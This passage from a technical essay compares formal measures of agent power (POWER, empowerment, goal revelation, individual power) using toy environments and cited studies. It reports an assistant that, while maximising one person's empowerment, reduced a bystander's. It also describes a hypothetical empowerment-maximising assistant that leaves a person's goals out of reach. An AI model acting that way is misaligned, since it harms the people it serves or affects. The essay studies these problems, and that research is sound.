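One example has five final states and a very large number of actions. Turning left leads to a place where the agent can easily reach either of two final states. Turning right leads to a place where one particular action leads to the third, another leads to the fourth, and every other action leads to the fifth. An agent that explores at random soon learns to reach every final state except the third and fourth. With uniform rewards and a long horizon, the right-hand place has a POWER of 3/4 and the left-hand place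 2/3. But for this agent the right-hand place is worth only 1/2, because it knows how to reach just one final state from there.

If an agent follows the same policy whatever the reward, and rewards are independent and identically distributed across states, its average reward is the mean of that distribution. For rewards uniform between 0 and 1, that is 1/2, whether the agent stands still, walks at random or always goes clockwise. Wide coverage raises this second version of POWER only if the agent changes its behaviour to suit the reward.

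### When more states mean more power

The fourth premise is partly right. If an agent gains a new option and everything else stays the same, it can still do at least as well on any goal, because it can ignore the option. But each extra option adds less than the one before. If the agent can reach N outcomes without fail, the one-step average reward is N/(N + 1). Going from 1 outcome to 8 raises it from 0.50 to 0.89, while going from 8 to 1,000 adds only another 0.11, even though empowerment more than triples, from 3 to 9.97 bits.

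Comparing two different sets of options is harder, because the answer depends on the goals. If the only rewarding state is a dead end, an agent already there has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues reply that such cases are unusual in a precise sense. Suppose state A offers a copy of every useful course of action available from state B, with different states in corresponding places, and also offers others. For every reward distribution that gives B more POWER, swapping the rewards of corresponding states produces a distribution that gives A more. So among all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states, at least as many favour A as favour B.

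This result requires one set of options to contain a copy of the other, and irregular noise can prevent that. It also counts every reassignment of rewards equally, but real goals favour some states over others. For example, someone who needs food may gain more from access to one kitchen than to a thousand empty rooms.

Even if no state matters more than another, empowerment can rank two places differently from average reward. Suppose one place offers two outcomes that the agent can always reach. Another offers three, but the agent misses 15% of the time and then lands on one of the other two at random. Empowerment is 1 bit in the first place and 0.83 in the second, while the average reward is 0.67 in the first and 0.69 in the second. Ji and colleagues give a similar example in their work on geometry. They also prove that, with finitely many states and a reward that favours none of them, the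 average reward from an agent's best skill is at least a fixed fraction of its effective empowerment. This bound is consistent with the example because a higher guaranteed minimum doesn't imply a higher reward.

Counting final states also ignores which combinations of states the agent can visit. Suppose an agent passes through one of two rooms and ends in one of two gardens. In one building each room leads only to its own garden, while in the other the agent can choose the room and the garden separately. In both buildings, empowerment over the agent's position is 1 bit after one step and 1 bit after two. If the four places have independent rewards drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the best total the agent can get averages 1.33 when the choices are separate and 1.23 when they aren't. Turner and colleagues use a similar pair of environments to argue for POWER over empowerment, though they note that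 measuring capacity over whole paths might solve the problem.

Other agents complicate the premise further. Suppose a driver takes a passenger to any of 16 rooms on request, and the passenger asks for rooms in random order. If the driver starts ignoring the requests and picks rooms at random, the record of visits looks the same, but the passenger's empowerment falls from 4 bits to zero. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) criticises reachability measures for missing such losses, since a state can remain accessible only because of other agents or outside forces. This criticism is exactly right without discounting (γ = 1). At γ = 0.9, the average reachability of the other rooms would fall from 0.90 to 0.36, so a discounted measure would reflect part of the loss.

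The driver's case shows that any figure for power assumes that other agents will keep behaving as they do now. If they respond to the agent's options, gaining an option can harm the agent. For example, a robber may threaten a clerk who has the key to a safe but leave alone a clerk who doesn't. Increasing one agent's power can also reduce another's. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) cites a preprint in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27% to 56% of generated environments. Turner and colleagues leave open when agents that seek POWER take it from others.

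### Influence without capability

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare three measures of a person's power when an AI system shares the environment. *Empowerment* here covers the whole path of future states, not just the final one. *Goal revelation* is the mutual information between the person's goal and the resulting path, which is how much an observer could learn about the goal from the path. *Individual power* measures how well the person could attain each of a set of possible goals.

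The definition of individual power comes from Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. For each goal g, the capability C(g) is the discounted probability that the person attains g when pursuing it, given a model of how they behave. Individual power combines these capabilities as

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ.

A person who can attain any of k goals with certainty, and no others, has log₂ k bits of power. Heitzig and Potham require ζ to be greater than 1, so that a few reliable goals count for more than many unlikely ones, and they suggest ζ = 2. Two certain goals give 1 bit whether ζ is 1 or 2, but four goals with a 50% chance each give 1 bit at ζ = 1 and zero at ζ = 2.

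The main result of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues puts the quantities in order:

floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from actions to path ≤ empowerment.

The lower bound on empowerment uses Fano's inequality, like the earlier conversion from success rates to bits, and assumes that goals are equally likely and that no path can satisfy two of them. If people usually attain their goals, the path must reveal a lot about which goal they had. The goal can affect the path only through the person's actions, so the path can't reveal more about the goal than about the actions. Empowerment is the most the path can reveal about the actions, over all ways of acting, so it is at least as large as what the path reveals about the goal.

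Individual power itself can exceed empowerment. The eight-target agent with a 20% chance of a miss has log₂(8 × 0.8) = 2.68 bits of individual power at ζ = 1, but 1.72 bits of empowerment. The floor calculated from those 2.68 bits is also 1.72 bits, so all four quantities in the chain are equal here.

Two constructed examples show that they can also be far apart. In the first, a person has four possible goals and three steps, alongside a board of seven switches. The AI system either lets the switches respond and blocks the way to every goal, or stops the switches from responding and leaves the way to every goal open. In the second, a person has two goals with one button for each, and each button brings about its goal 90% of the time. A rewired version swaps the two outcomes.

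| Situation | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches respond, goals blocked | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Goals respond, switches blocked | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |
| Two buttons, correctly wired | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 90% |
| Two buttons, outcomes swapped | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 0% |

At each of three steps, the person can flip one of the seven switches or none, which gives 8³ = 512 paths, or 9 bits. When the goals respond instead, the person can go to any of four goals at any of the three steps or never go, which gives 13 paths. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore choose the switches and leave every goal out of reach. A person playing with the board could visit many states, all by choice, so the first three premises would hold even though they had no power over anything they wanted. In the rewired device, influence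 is intact and the outcome identifies the goal perfectly whenever the device doesn't fail, but the person always gets the wrong outcome or none. They could recover by learning to press the other button, but individual power doesn't count that possibility because it takes their current behaviour as given.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, eight actions and five outcomes, and treated every outcome as a possible goal. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. Empowerment and revelation were highest in the same state in 57.8% of the environments, and revelation and the floor were in 41.8%. Two unrelated scores would agree on the best of 50 states only 2% of the time, not half the time as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' comparison to a coin flip suggests. The measures therefore agree fairly well when every outcome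 is a goal and nothing is miswired. The constructed examples show that this agreement can disappear when either condition fails.

### False positives and false negatives

If an agent in a deterministic world has ended in N different states after the same number of steps from the same start, its potential empowerment at that start is at least log₂ N bits over that many steps. In a noisy world, without a log of actions or requests, an agent with no control could have produced the same record. Coverage well above the random-action baseline is evidence that the agent selects its actions, but not that it responds to requests. Low coverage sets an upper limit only on the control the agent exercised while it was observed.

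Mistakes in both directions have different causes, and each calls for a different further observation.

| Possible explanation of the record | Mistake | Observation that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Wide coverage from environment noise | False positive | Repeat the same behaviour from the same start and compare the endings |
| Wide coverage from rolling dice | False positive | Request states at random and compare the success rate with 1/N |
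| Wide coverage from being carried | False positive | Make the agent inactive, or vary what the carrier does |
| Narrow coverage with options unused | False negative | Request states that the agent rarely or never visits |

If an agent responds to what it observes, "the same behaviour" in the test for noise should mean the same skill or request. Replaying a fixed list of actions would make such an agent look less capable than it is, as the slippery corridor example showed.

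When the dice-roller fails to carry out a request, the limit is in the agent rather than its environment, since the buttons still work. The table's test for noise is a test of the environment.

Experiments by Krakovna and colleagues show why comparing what happens with what would happen if an agent did nothing helps to identify an agent that is merely carried. In one grid world, a conveyor belt takes sushi to a person who eats it. An agent penalised for losing reachability compared with the starting state took the sushi off the belt, because eating it was irreversible. When the baseline was what would have happened without the agent's actions, the agent left the sushi alone. The same comparison would show that the cart visits all the rooms even if its passenger does nothing. But another agent may provide transport only on request, so an observer should also check whether different requests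 lead to different rooms.

Logs of requests can reveal control even if the agent passes through many states on its way. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the share of runs that satisfy the requested goal, P, with the share of all goals that a typical run satisfies, Q. For equally likely requests, goal revelation is at least

P log₂(P/Q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − Q)).

On the ring of 100 states, a random walk of 10,000 steps passes through nearly every state, requested or not. The walk does not depend on the request, so P and Q are equal and the formula gives zero. An agent that takes the shortest route to the requested state and stops there always satisfies the request. Its path includes 26 states on average, counting the start, so the formula gives log₂(100/26), or 1.94 bits. That is well below the 6.64 bits in the choice of state, because the formula does not account for where the agent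 stops.

Options an agent hasn't used are the hardest to assess. If an agent that has stayed in one place reaches a state when asked, it already had that option. If it fails, the state may be unreachable, or the agent may not know how to get there. The agent may succeed after being trained with a reward for reaching the state, but if it still fails, either explanation remains possible, as with the two rare actions in Turner and colleagues' example. We can establish that no policy would reach the state only from the transition probabilities, which come from the environment's rules or from enough trials of each action.
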